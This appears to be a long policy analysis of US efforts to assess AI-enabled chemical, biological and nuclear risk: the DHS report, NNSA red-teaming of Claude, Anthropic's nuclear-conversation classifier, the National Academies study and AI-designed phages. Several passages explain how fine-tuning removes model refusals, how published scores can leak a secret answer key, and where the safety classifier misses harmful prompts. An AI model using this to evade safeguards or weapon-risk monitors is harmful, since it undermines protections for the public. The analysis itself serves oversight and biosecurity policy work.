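So it matters which findings are secret. Without the common classification guidance that DHS wanted, one agency might let the group publish ProtDraft's test results while another treated similar results as classified. AI makes it harder to decide what to classify, because a model can combine individually harmless facts into something sensitive, which Callahan compared to a mosaic. Clear rules would also help the group plan its research, because it would know in advance which experiments might produce results it could not share.

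An evaluator might apply DHS's proposed thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" by asking a chatbot a fixed set of questions and failing it if any answer gave too much practical help. This method would work poorly for ProtDraft, which returns protein sequences instead of answers. ProtDraft would need a different test, perhaps one that checks whether it will design a protein resembling a known toxin.

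Companies have since set their own thresholds, which describe what a model can do overall, whereas DHS was apparently thinking of individual answers. By March 2025, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic and Google were asking whether a model could help non-experts produce and deploy a weapon. Google also considered help for experts, but limited its examples to biological attacks. OpenAI used a series of levels, from easier access to public information up to planning and carrying out a whole attack without human intervention. These thresholds differ enough that two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model, which is the inconsistency DHS had hoped to reduce.

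If ProtDraft passes its tests, the group has to decide how much of it to release. Under "granular release practices", it could perhaps offer the tool through a website, publish the code without the weights, or send the weights only to laboratories it had vetted. The choice matters because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Riotta instead describes this recommendation as encouraging developers to release code and weights voluntarily. FedScoop and Nextgov are more convincing because they quote the phrase "granular release practices". MeriTalk quotes a related recommendation for guardrails against the theft or leakage of sensitive weights. DHS suggested that these could include cybersecurity training and programmes to detect disloyal staff.

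If the group keeps the weights and runs a website, it can carry out know-your-customer checks, asking users for their name, institution and purpose and perhaps limiting what new users can do. A cloud laboratory that makes ProtDraft's proteins could run its own check. These checks would deter casual users, but a researcher with a real university post and bad intentions might pass them easily. They also stop working if the group releases the weights, because once anyone can download ProtDraft, the group no longer knows who its users are. Even so, Callahan told Nover that open models were not the focus of the report and that she was more concerned with what data a model contained.

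DHS recommended "safe harbour" reporting for people who may hesitate to disclose a hazard for fear of getting into trouble. An example would be a student using ProtDraft for a legitimate project when it proposes what looks like a new toxin. As Callahan explained it to Nover, people in laboratories and companies would report anything suspicious, and someone who had created a hazard by accident could be protected from civil or criminal action. FedScoop also reported a suggestion that biological laboratories appoint an official to oversee the move from digital design to physical work. The student could then go to that official before anyone made the protein.

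### Whether to regulate

Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating or overseeing AI models. Callahan preferred to start with voluntary measures, and she defended that choice in several interviews.

Speed was one of her reasons. She told FedScoop that Biden and Mayorkas both thought AI regulation might not be effective because it was reactive and would probably address "yesterday's problem". This concern has some merit, since a rule written around one generation of models can soon miss the important ones, and even the computing thresholds in Biden's order were provisional. But Biden attached those thresholds to a legal duty to report, so he evidently thought some mandatory rules were worth having.

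Callahan also thought agencies could do a lot with existing laws, including those on export controls, foreign investment, intellectual property and privacy. Export controls, for example, might stop ProtDraft's developers from sending its weights to certain countries, but they would do little about someone misusing the tool inside the United States. She acknowledged that responsibility was spread across many agencies, which she saw as a weakness but also as a strength, because the government could approach a problem from several directions. She told Nover it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the security rules for sites holding dangerous chemicals. Congress had let their legal authority lapse in July 2023.

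Drawing on her earlier work in online advertising, she argued that the government should give AI developers clear safety standards early. She told the Washington AI Network that advertising companies had agreed to regulate themselves in the early 2000s but had no common standards. Each applied the commitments in its own way, and the result was "a race to the bottom". She feared the same would happen with the AI safety commitments that leading developers had made to Biden in 2023.

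Callahan said that the advertising scheme had lacked a real enforcement mechanism, and her example also supports the tougher conclusion that better guidance would not provide one for AI. A company that finds the standards expensive can still ignore them while its competitors follow them. She suggested that a developer that broke its commitments might face civil penalties, but she did not explain under which law. Such penalties would also give companies a reason to promise less.

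Callahan wanted DHS to use its existing powers first and ask Congress for new laws only after it had identified gaps. But DHS had already found that current rules did not account for harmful sequences made with AI, and that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing the technology. Callahan herself said that the safe harbour might need regulation. She did not explain in any of these interviews how serious a gap would have to be before DHS asked for a law.

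Both sides of this dispute have reasonable grounds for caution. Harvard's Belfer Center describes a choice between competing security risks, in which heavy regulation could slow American medicine and AI, while weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. DHS could have offered Biden a narrow option, such as mandatory testing for only the riskiest design tools, and explained its drawbacks, but none of the press accounts describes one.

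DHS met the request in part. It identified kinds of model that deserved concern, and its proposals touched on all four activities listed in the order, from training to use. Since the order asked about "regulating or overseeing", DHS could fairly recommend oversight alone. It fell short on safety evaluations. CSET had read the order as calling for recommendations on potential evaluation requirements, but DHS proposed a framework that built on voluntary commitments. Nextgov noted that none of the recommendations was enforceable. ProtDraft's developers, for example, could have declined every step described above without breaking any proposed rule. A DHS spokesperson said that the office would explore how to carry out the recommendations through existing coordination groups.

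Federal policy has since stayed close to Callahan's preference, even under a different president. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, continues to rely on voluntary evaluations and agencies' existing powers. Under the order, the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but they can refuse, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

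## The Energy Department's classified nuclear report and model testing

Most of what the public knows about the DOE nuclear report comes from one article. Callahan told FedScoop in May 2024 that DOE had received a request for a "parallel report" on nuclear threats, and that her office had therefore "ceded" radiological and nuclear questions to it. A DOE spokesperson told the reporter that the work was "ongoing". Neither said who had asked for the report, when it was due or who would receive it.

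The spokesperson's comment is a second source, besides Callahan, for the report's existence. But no known public record shows that DOE finished the report, delivered it or issued a summary. DOE could have given Biden a classified report without announcing it, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that the work stopped.

Official lists of achievements also leave it unclear whether DOE finished a nuclear report. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 30 October announced that agencies had completed all of the more than one hundred actions the order set for its first year. The order did not require a nuclear report, so this could be true even if DOE had not finished one. Its section on safety and security credits DOE with assessing AI risks to the power grid and testing AI models, but does not mention a nuclear report. NNSA's *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* (2024), an unclassified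 plan sent to Congress that September, lists achievements as specific as removing 49 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from partner countries, but no report on AI.

DOE may have finished the report without announcing it, absorbed the work into the testing programme that NNSA was building, or dropped it. The first seems most likely, though this is a guess, because the staff working on the report in May still had about eight months before Biden left office.

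Radiological weapons may have received less attention than either department intended. Callahan left both radiological and nuclear questions to DOE, but she and the spokesperson each described DOE's report as being about nuclear threats. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", doesn't need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and someone could make one with caesium from a hospital's blood irradiator. If DOE's report covered only nuclear threats, neither report covered radiological weapons in any depth.

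### Why nuclear tests are hard to publish

DHS could discuss biology in public partly because much of the science was already public. Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, restricted data, which the government protects under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. NNSA gets its authority from the same law.

In the national security memorandum on AI that the White House (2024) issued on 24 October 2024, Biden told DOE to build facilities that could use restricted data when testing AI models, and to recommend any steps needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure of that data. But his instructions for chemical and biological tests refer to "sensitive and/or classified information" and do not mention restricted data.

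Secrecy also affects who can do the testing. A company can test its model for biological weapons risks by hiring biologists and using published benchmarks, but it may not be able to tell whether the model has answered a question about nuclear weapons correctly, because many of the people who know are not free to say. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives the sensitivity of this information as the reason a private company would struggle to evaluate the nuclear risk alone.

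A test can reveal sensitive information even if it contains no weapon design. An expert writing questions for a chatbot would probably concentrate on the steps where weapons programmes most often fail, since help with the easy steps matters less. Anyone who saw the questions, even without the answers, would learn which steps the expert considered hardest.

Scores can also reveal answers. Suppose NNSA published 100 multiple-choice questions and each model's total score but kept the answer key secret. An outsider puts the same questions to two models and finds that their answers differ on only one. If NNSA gave the first model 71 and the second 70, the first model's answer to that question must be correct. Models' answers vary between attempts, which would make the comparison less reliable, but an outsider could repeat it with many models.

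NNSA could avoid that problem by publishing the scores and withholding the questions, but would-be weapon makers could then use the scores to see which model was most worth using. This would be especially awkward for a model whose weights were already public.

Redaction has also become less reliable. In the memorandum, Biden noted that AI systems had extracted information from redacted and anonymised data, and told DOE, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify. This gives DOE reason to be wary of releasing a redacted nuclear report. A short statement written for the public, for example on whether any model had given meaningful help, would carry much less of this risk.

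### NNSA's first tests

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, the month DHS sent Biden its report. NNSA specialists red-teamed the model to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, in a top secret environment. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

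NNSA was therefore testing Claude while DOE was preparing its nuclear report. The results would have been an obvious inclusion, but no source connects the tests to the report. Because the findings were sensitive, Anthropic did not publish them. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

DOE was also building the more general facilities that section 4.1(b) of the order had called for. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 26 July announced that DOE had developed and expanded its testbeds and evaluation tools. DOE was using them to study risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security, and to try out new AI hardware and software. By the end of October, the White House had also reported that DOE had used them to test the risk that models posed to nuclear security, but it did not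 name the models or give any results.

NNSA's September plan listed two AI tasks for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. The agency would put in place a "comprehensive, scalable, and repeatable framework" for assessing how AI could advance a nuclear capability, and develop red-teaming for a wide range of open-source and industry systems. Anyone, including NNSA, can test open-source models without a company's permission.

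NNSA still listed the framework as future work in September 2024, so DOE probably had no settled method when it was preparing the nuclear report that spring. The department may have had to rely on expert judgement and early red-teaming. Its staff would have had better access to classified information than the DHS staff, but some of the same difficulty in measuring what a model could do.

The plan does not list how much NNSA expected to spend on this. The agency requested $512 million for all its counterterrorism and counterproliferation work in fiscal 2025, 16.4% more than Congress had provided in 2023, but most of that work has nothing to do with chatbots. Wendin Smith, the official who spoke to Axios about the Claude tests, ran that part of the agency.

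### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's memorandum formally gave NNSA the lead on nuclear risk. The AI Safety Institute was to be the main contact for companies and to run voluntary, unclassified tests for most dangers, including biological and chemical weapons. Biden expressly excluded nuclear risk from the Institute's remit and assigned it to DOE. He also gave NNSA responsibility for the radiological risks that DHS had ceded earlier in the year.

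The next table compares the instructions for the two groups of weapons. The dates count forward from 24 October 2024.

| Task | Nuclear and radiological | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified testing | NNSA to develop the ability by 21 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models by 22 April 2025 |
| Classified testing | NNSA to develop the ability by 21 February 2025 | DOE, DHS and the Institute to produce a roadmap by 22 May 2025, and DOE to start a pilot by 21 July 2025 |
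| Guidance to developers on measuring the danger | Not among the listed topics | Institute to issue it by 22 April 2025 |
| Account to the President | DOE assessment by 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Part of an Institute report by 21 July 2025, then at least yearly |

For biology and chemistry, the government would begin with unclassified tests and work out how to run classified ones, while NNSA would have classified facilities from the start. Biden asked for guidance to help developers measure biological and chemical risks, but not nuclear risks. Every date in the table fell after he left office, so his successor's officials would have to do the work.

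NNSA was to build automated tests that it could update regularly, along with an interface for human red-teamers. Automated tests let an agency compare many models quickly, while red-teamers can change their approach when a model refuses or gives a partial answer. By 22 April 2025, NNSA was to be able to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model at a suitable classification level.

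Some tests were to use models in their ordinary form, and others were to follow fine-tuning, which is additional training on selected material. Fine-tuning matters because it can remove a model's refusal to answer questions that it is able to answer. A hostile user could do the same to a model with public weights. To fine-tune a private model, NNSA would need the company's help or a copy of the weights.

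The *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* therefore called for technical and legal arrangements to move private models into government facilities quickly and securely. One commenter on a copy posted to LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, expected at least one agency to quietly keep a model for its own use. The commenter offered no evidence, but companies guard their model weights closely and would have reason to want a guarantee against this. Testing was voluntary, so a company that did not trust the arrangements could decline.

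In its yearly assessment for the President, DOE was to summarise each model evaluation, recommend any corrective action and judge whether the testing methods were good enough. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) called the assessment an annual report on the nuclear and radiological risks of AI models. It is separate from the DOE nuclear report, which DOE was already preparing five months before Biden signed the memorandum. The clause on the yearly assessment does not mention publication or Congress.

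The memorandum also has a classified annex. According to the memorandum's public opening, in the copy published by CNAS (2024), the annex covers additional sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Officials described it similarly to AFP, in a story that SpaceDaily carried. The annex may contain nuclear instructions, but there is no sign that Biden attached DOE's findings to it.

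The day after the memorandum, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) confirmed that NNSA would lead nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government. The department's undated web page *AI* makes the same claim in the present tense. The page lists a blog post from 3 June 2025, so DOE was still describing its role this way more than four months into Trump's second term.

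### What NNSA told Congress in 2025

NNSA's acting head, Teresa Robbins, briefly addressed the subject before a House subcommittee on 7 May 2025. Robbins (2025), in *Testimony Statement of Teresa Robbins*, wrote that her agency was using "innovative red-teaming techniques" to reduce the risk of an adversary or non-state group developing a weapon of mass destruction with AI. She named no models, gave no results and did not mention the memorandum's April deadline for model evaluations, which had passed two weeks earlier.

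Robbins also listed AI among technologies that "lower the barrier to access nuclear technical expertise", which she presented as a potential risk. This is the closest her statement came to a public NNSA judgement on the danger. Even with excellent instructions, a terrorist group would still have to obtain highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Robbins reported in the same statement that NNSA had eliminated more than 7,345 kilograms of these materials, enough for several hundred weapons.

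Expert help could matter more to a government that already has the material. DOE's AI page describes NNSA's plans to use models to speed up weapon simulations, and suggests that AI could drastically shorten the time needed to field a new weapon. This suggests that testing models only on beginners' questions would miss part of the problem. It does not show that a chatbot would do much for a beginner, because NNSA has decades of test data and some of the world's fastest computers.

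### A classifier built from secret knowledge

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that came out of its work with NNSA. The AI system was designed to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The project shows how an agency can put secret expertise to public use without publishing it.

After a year of red-teaming Claude, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and the staff turned it into a classifier that could run during a conversation.

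Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA could not share all it knew and Anthropic did not want to hand over users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

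In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged no benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that the classifier labeled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

All the errors in Anthropic's test were missed harmful prompts. They amounted to 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. With 300 prompts, that would mean about 219 harmful prompts, 81 benign ones and 11 misses.

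The classifier raised no false alarms on 81 benign prompts, which is encouraging, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence. Even a much lower rate could cause trouble in real use, where harmful conversations are far less common than in the test. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 nuclear conversations, 100 of them harmful, a classifier that caught 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct.

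The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic applied it to a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing current events. Anthropic passed these to a second system that reviews several conversations together, which correctly identified them as harmless. This second step makes the classifier more useful, but the test result of no false positives does not describe how the classifier performs with real users.

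Anthropic also reported that the classifier had caught the company's own red-teamers, who were using deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial prompts in one respect, since nobody wrote these conversations to test the classifier. But Anthropic did not say how many of the red-teamers' prompts the classifier missed. It described performance on real traffic as good without giving a detection rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many harmful conversations went unflagged.

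The headline figures are also in some doubt. Axios reported that Anthropic used artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic describes the prompts as test cases, but also says that staff refined the system after seeing results. Unless they held back a fresh set of prompts for the final measurement, the figures may somewhat overstate how well the classifier works.

Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts without the prompts and NNSA's list. They also cannot tell what NNSA left off the list to make it shareable. If NNSA omitted the most sensitive signs, the classifier could do well on the published measure and still miss the conversations that would worry a weapons designer most. NNSA's specialists are better placed to judge this, but they helped build the system, and neither they nor Anthropic has published an independent evaluation.

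The classifier is also limited because it detects dangerous requests and does not measure how much Claude's answers would help. A clumsy request for a bomb design should trigger it even if Claude could not give a useful answer. NNSA's red-teaming was the part of the work that could show whether Claude could provide dangerous information, but the August announcement did not include those results.

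Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt it. Each company would still need NNSA's cooperation to check a version adapted to its own models and users.

On 27 February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) raised the possible effect on the nuclear partnership. A ban on using Claude would not necessarily stop NNSA from testing it for dangers, but a broad reading could cover both.

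## The National Academies study that the order commissioned

In March 2025, nearly two months after Trump revoked the order, the National Academies published the biosecurity study that Biden had told the Defense Department to commission, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). In the preface, the two chairs of the committee that wrote it trace the project to the order and name the Defense Department as the sponsor. Fuller (2025) announced the study in a news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, last updated on 14 March.

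### How the committee worked

The committee's twelve members came from universities, companies such as Microsoft and Ginkgo Bioworks, DOE's genome institute and elsewhere. Officials from the Defense Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office briefed it on 21 June 2024 and asked for a balanced account of benefits and risks. According to MeriTalk, DHS published its own report the same day. The committee could therefore have used that report, but did not cite it in the chapter on the risks of biological design.

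The committee worked from published research and from experts who spoke at three public meetings between August and October. The speakers included David Baker and John Jumper, two of the three winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The committee also commissioned a review of the AI models, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), from a Stanford researcher who builds them.

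There is no sign of a restricted version of the study. According to the National Academies, the committee saw no classified information and wrote an unclassified report. Some meeting sessions were closed, however, and the nine outside reviewers' comments remain confidential. The committee also said it was assessing the science, not the threat, so it did not try to estimate who might want to make a biological weapon.

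The study covered only models trained or fine-tuned on biological data, and left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The order had given models trained on biological data as one example of how AI might increase biosecurity risks, so the committee answered a narrower question than the one it was given.

### Toxins, altered viruses and new viruses

Biological engineers work in a cycle, designing something, building it, testing it and using the results to improve the design. The National Academies found that AI helped mainly with the design and the ideas that come before it. An AI tool can propose thousands of drug molecules in days, which would probably take researchers years, but someone still has to make and test them.

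The committee thought AI already made a difference for toxins and other single molecules, because existing tools could design new toxins and redesign known ones. These tools had good data to learn from. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Scientists can measure a protein's shape directly, which gives a model a clear target.

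The National Academies warned that a redesigned toxin might have a sequence unfamiliar enough to get past a DNA seller's screening. But its designer would still have to make and test it, and current AI models struggled to meet several requirements at once. The committee expected any harm to stay local because a toxin does not reproduce or spread from person to person.

The committee was more doubtful that AI could make an existing virus more dangerous. A model might predict one very specific feature, but virulence (how severe a disease the virus causes) and transmissibility depend on many parts of the virus acting together, and on the host. To learn these traits, a model would need genetic sequences paired with reliable measurements of how each virus behaves, and few such datasets exist. Scientists have deposited more than 15 million genome sequences of the covid virus in GISAID, a shared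 database, but have tested only a small fraction of them for traits such as the ability to evade antibodies.

Gene therapy suggests that the benefit of better data has limits. Researchers have relatively good data on adeno-associated viruses, which cannot replicate on their own and which doctors use to carry treatments into cells. But researchers still could not rely on a single AI design to target a new kind of cell. They had to generate many designs and narrow them down through repeated testing.

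The committee judged that no available tool could design an entirely new virus, and it knew of no dataset that could train a model to do so. Protein design tools had been trained mostly on static protein shapes and were poor at predicting how proteins move. The committee still considered a new virus the most serious of the three possibilities, because it could cause an epidemic and health officials would have little information to help them respond.

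In its summary, the committee wrote that no available tool could design a virus "de novo", meaning from scratch. Its formal conclusion, in the chapter on risks, covers only agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, and this narrower version has held up better.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute described the first working viruses with complete genomes designed by AI, in a preprint titled *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper on 6 August 2026. Brian Hie, the committee's consultant, led the study.

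*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, describes using two models trained on genetic sequences, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria and not people, animals or plants. The researchers used ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, as their template. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reported that they generated and filtered thousands of candidates and built 285. Sixteen of these, or 5.6%, produced viable phages. Some outcompeted ΦX174 in the laboratory, and a mixture of them worked against bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174.

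A model can now design a complete, working viral genome, which the committee's summary had described as not possible. The summary could still be defended, because the committee used "de novo" for designs made without an existing example, and this model had a template. But few readers would have understood the term so narrowly.

The result also weakens part of the committee's argument about data. The committee thought that a model would need sequences linked to known traits to design new disease-causing viruses. According to Hie, the Evo model was trained to predict the next unit of a DNA sequence, without labels for what the sequence does. With filtering and laboratory tests, this training was apparently enough to find some phage genomes that work. This is probably because natural genomes come from organisms that survived, so even unlabelled sequences contain clues about what is viable. They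 contain far less information about how sick a virus would make people or how well it would spread, so the committee's argument is still strong for those traits.

The experiment does not show that AI can design a human pathogen. The researchers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of the relevant training data, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature*, so the result cannot show how well a model trained on those viruses would do. Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that phage genomes like these are also relatively small, though he called the work an important milestone. A human virus also has to get past an immune system and spread between people, which is much harder to predict or test than whether a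 phage succeeds in bacteria. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, in Scientific American, reported scientists' worries about misuse, and its headline did not mention bacteria.

About 94% of the designs did not work, and the researchers had to build and test them to find out which ones did. This supports the committee's view that laboratory work is a bottleneck, although a well-equipped team can evidently get through it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, which covers events as late as September 2026, makes the same point.

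There is very little other research to compare with this experiment. In a recent review, CAS, the American Chemical Society division that indexes scientific literature, counted 88 documents on genetic design, only eight of which dealt with whole genomes or chromosomes.

### What the committee recommended

Only one of the committee's seven recommendations was mainly about watching for dangerous AI capabilities. In it, the committee asked the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute to develop an "if-then" strategy, in which a new dataset or capability would prompt a closer look. For example, if scientists established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the agencies would evaluate whether models could use those links to predict or design a more virulent virus. The committee treated data as an early warning because a model usually cannot learn a skill until good data for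 it exists.

The phage result is a useful test of the strategy. One of the committee's examples was that if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", the agencies should assess the risk of bioweapon development. Sixteen successes in 285 attempts may or may not count as predictable, because the committee left the thresholds for others to work out. But a phage is a virus, and missing a real change would be much worse than doing an unnecessary assessment, so the sensible reading is that the condition has been close enough to met since the preprint appeared.

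The other six recommendations were about research and data. The committee wanted agencies to keep studying infectious agents and monitoring outbreaks, to fund AI tools for developing vaccines and treatments, and to set up a partnership with industry that they could activate quickly in an emergency. It also wanted the agencies to pay for well-organised public datasets, maintain biological databases as strategic assets and explore central repositories for training data. None of the seven recommendations would restrict who may build or use a model.

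The National Academies mainly called for more research on screening DNA orders. The committee considered screening an important checkpoint but an imperfect one, partly because future benchtop machines could let people make DNA without a commercial supplier. In a commentary published with the phage paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University have since called for a legal requirement to screen orders, Xinhua reported. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) asked for investment in model evaluation and in "adaptive" screening.

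### Checking the DHS report against the study

DHS and the Academies both consulted experts, but readers can check far more of the Academies' work because the committee named its members, speakers and reviewers and cited its sources. For example, the Academies criticised an early experiment in which students asked chatbots for information on creating a pathogen, because the students' prompts were so detailed that they might have contained the answers. Readers can look up that experiment and judge whether the criticism is fair. Callahan's interviews and the coverage of the DHS report describe whom her office consulted, but not which evidence supported which claim.

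DHS may still have had better evidence on some points, since it could ask companies about unpublished tests and draw on classified information. The committee may have had its own bias, because some members worked for organisations that develop biological design tools and might have been reluctant to see those tools restricted. The study lists members' affiliations, so readers can take this into account.

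The committee's findings bear on the main DHS claims as follows:

| DHS claim or proposal | Effect of the Academies' findings |
|---|---|
| Physical production is still a hurdle | Support it for biological weapons, with detailed reasons |
| Existing rules do not account for harmful sequences made with AI | Support it, most clearly for redesigned toxins |
| Biological design tools could help create new threats | Narrow it to toxins and perhaps specific viral traits, as of early 2025 |
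| Cloud laboratories might offer a way round the hurdle | Narrow it in part |
| Developers should apply stricter access standards to design tools | Show a cost that DHS's critics could cite |
| Public training material should exclude sensitive data | Give reasons for caution |
| Chatbots could help people without training | Leave it almost untouched |
| AI could help people make chemical weapons | Leave it almost untouched |

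The committee found that automated laboratories were usually built for one purpose and needed a lot of money and human input. This makes it less likely that an attacker could soon automate a whole project, but it does little to address DHS's concern about anonymous remote customers.

The committee commented briefly on chatbots, writing that language models were improving but could not yet reason well, which limited their ability to plan a laboratory protocol. That assessment was soon out of date, judging by the written benchmarks that Hong and colleagues cite.

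Access controls had already delayed one group of legitimate users. Vaccine researchers told the committee that they had wanted to use AlphaFold 3 to design an mpox vaccine, but its developers had planned to block work on certain viral sequences and initially denied them access, which they got after several weeks. The National Academies took this as evidence that screening users is difficult, and a delay of that length could be harmful in an outbreak. But this is a single case, and the kind of know-your-customer check DHS wanted might have given the team access sooner.

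DHS and the committee differed most over data. DHS wanted sensitive information kept out of public training material, while the committee wanted more public data and warned that leaving out harmful agents might weaken models intended for vaccine design. Agencies could do both if they could identify a small amount of dangerous data and release the rest. The National Academies doubted this would be easy, because biology advances in small steps and it is very hard to tell beforehand which information needs protection.

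## What the 2025 revocation ended and what continued

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders, including Executive Order 14110 on AI. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt with what agencies had already done under the AI order. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated page of the US Code, reproduces the second order in full.

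Section 5 of that order required the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to "immediately review" all agency policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order. They had to identify any that might conflict with the new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed.

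The revocation therefore ended the order but not everything agencies had done under it. An existing measure could continue unless officials decided against it. The only items Section 5 named for revision were two budget-office memoranda. It set no date for finishing the rest of the review and did not require the advisers to publish their decisions, so what happened to each CBRN measure has to be traced separately. The new policy gave officials grounds to keep some of these measures, because it listed national security among the purposes of AI dominance.

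### The effect on the reports

By January 2025, agencies had finished the order's main CBRN assignments. DHS had published its report, and the Defense Department had commissioned the National Academies' study, which came out in March despite the revocation.

The revocation also did not make the DOE nuclear report public. The Atomic Energy Act and classification rules separate from Biden's AI order keep nuclear weapons information secret. Executive Order 14148 also left in place Biden's separate October 2024 memorandum, which gave NNSA the lead on testing AI models for nuclear risks. The order gave the national security adviser 45 days to review Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

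The revocation ended continuing duties under the order. For example, the order no longer required DHS to stress-test DNA screening every year, and the council of senior officials who had overseen the order no longer had its deadlines to enforce. Biden had never ordered agencies to carry out the DHS recommendations, so the revocation ended no duty to do so. DHS had addressed them to Biden, who left office seven months after they became public, and his successor had no obligation to answer them.

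### Company reporting

The reporting rules in section 4.2 were the order's main ongoing requirement for AI companies. The order had instructed Commerce to collect the reports, so that instruction lapsed when the order was revoked on 20 January. The Defense Production Act is still law, and a president could use it to issue a similar instruction. Any formal demands Commerce had already sent to companies would have fallen under the section 5 review, but Trump's January orders did not mention them.

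Trump's 2026 order relies on voluntary testing, which suggests that the reporting duty had ended. This is not proof, because a company could be free to decline a government test and still have to report its own results. But if the administration had wanted to require reports, it would probably have done so in that order.

Biden's rule entitled officials to the results of companies' own tests, including embarrassing ones. Under voluntary testing, government specialists examine models themselves, which may produce better evidence, but they see only the models that companies choose to submit.

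### Fewer people to follow up

By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security and coordinating the many agencies that deal with biological hazards. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story from August 2026 carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributes this figure to three former officials, two of whom had worked for both Biden and Trump. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and three former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

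According to the former officials, the small group that handled the subject instead included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in biosecurity, and an Air Force doctor. The fellow could not have read the DOE nuclear report or any classified results of AI model tests.

The White House also removed everyone from its pandemic preparedness office, whose director was one of the five officials due to receive the National Academies' study. It revived the office in the spring of 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. The National Security Council's health security unit closed, and reorganisations broke up the parts of DHS and of the national intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

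The Inquirer's story does not name the CWMD Office, which wrote the DHS report. Its description fits the office, which ran air samplers to detect biological attacks, but could also fit other parts of DHS. The story also does not establish whether the office closed, shrank or moved. Congress created the office in 2018, so its legal existence did not depend on Biden's AI order. It had already begun losing staff under Biden, when Congress was slow to renew it.

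The former officials spoke anonymously, but most had served under both presidents, and their accounts broadly agreed. A White House official did not answer the newspaper's questions about staffing, but said the administration was strengthening a Biden-era policy on DNA screening, which the official described as inadequate and technically limited even though Biden had a large staff to develop it. The official wrote that the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing".

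An analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, although the administration proposed further cuts. The White House seems to have lost programme coordinators faster than agencies lost programme funding. This matters for the DHS recommendations because most of them needed several agencies to cooperate.

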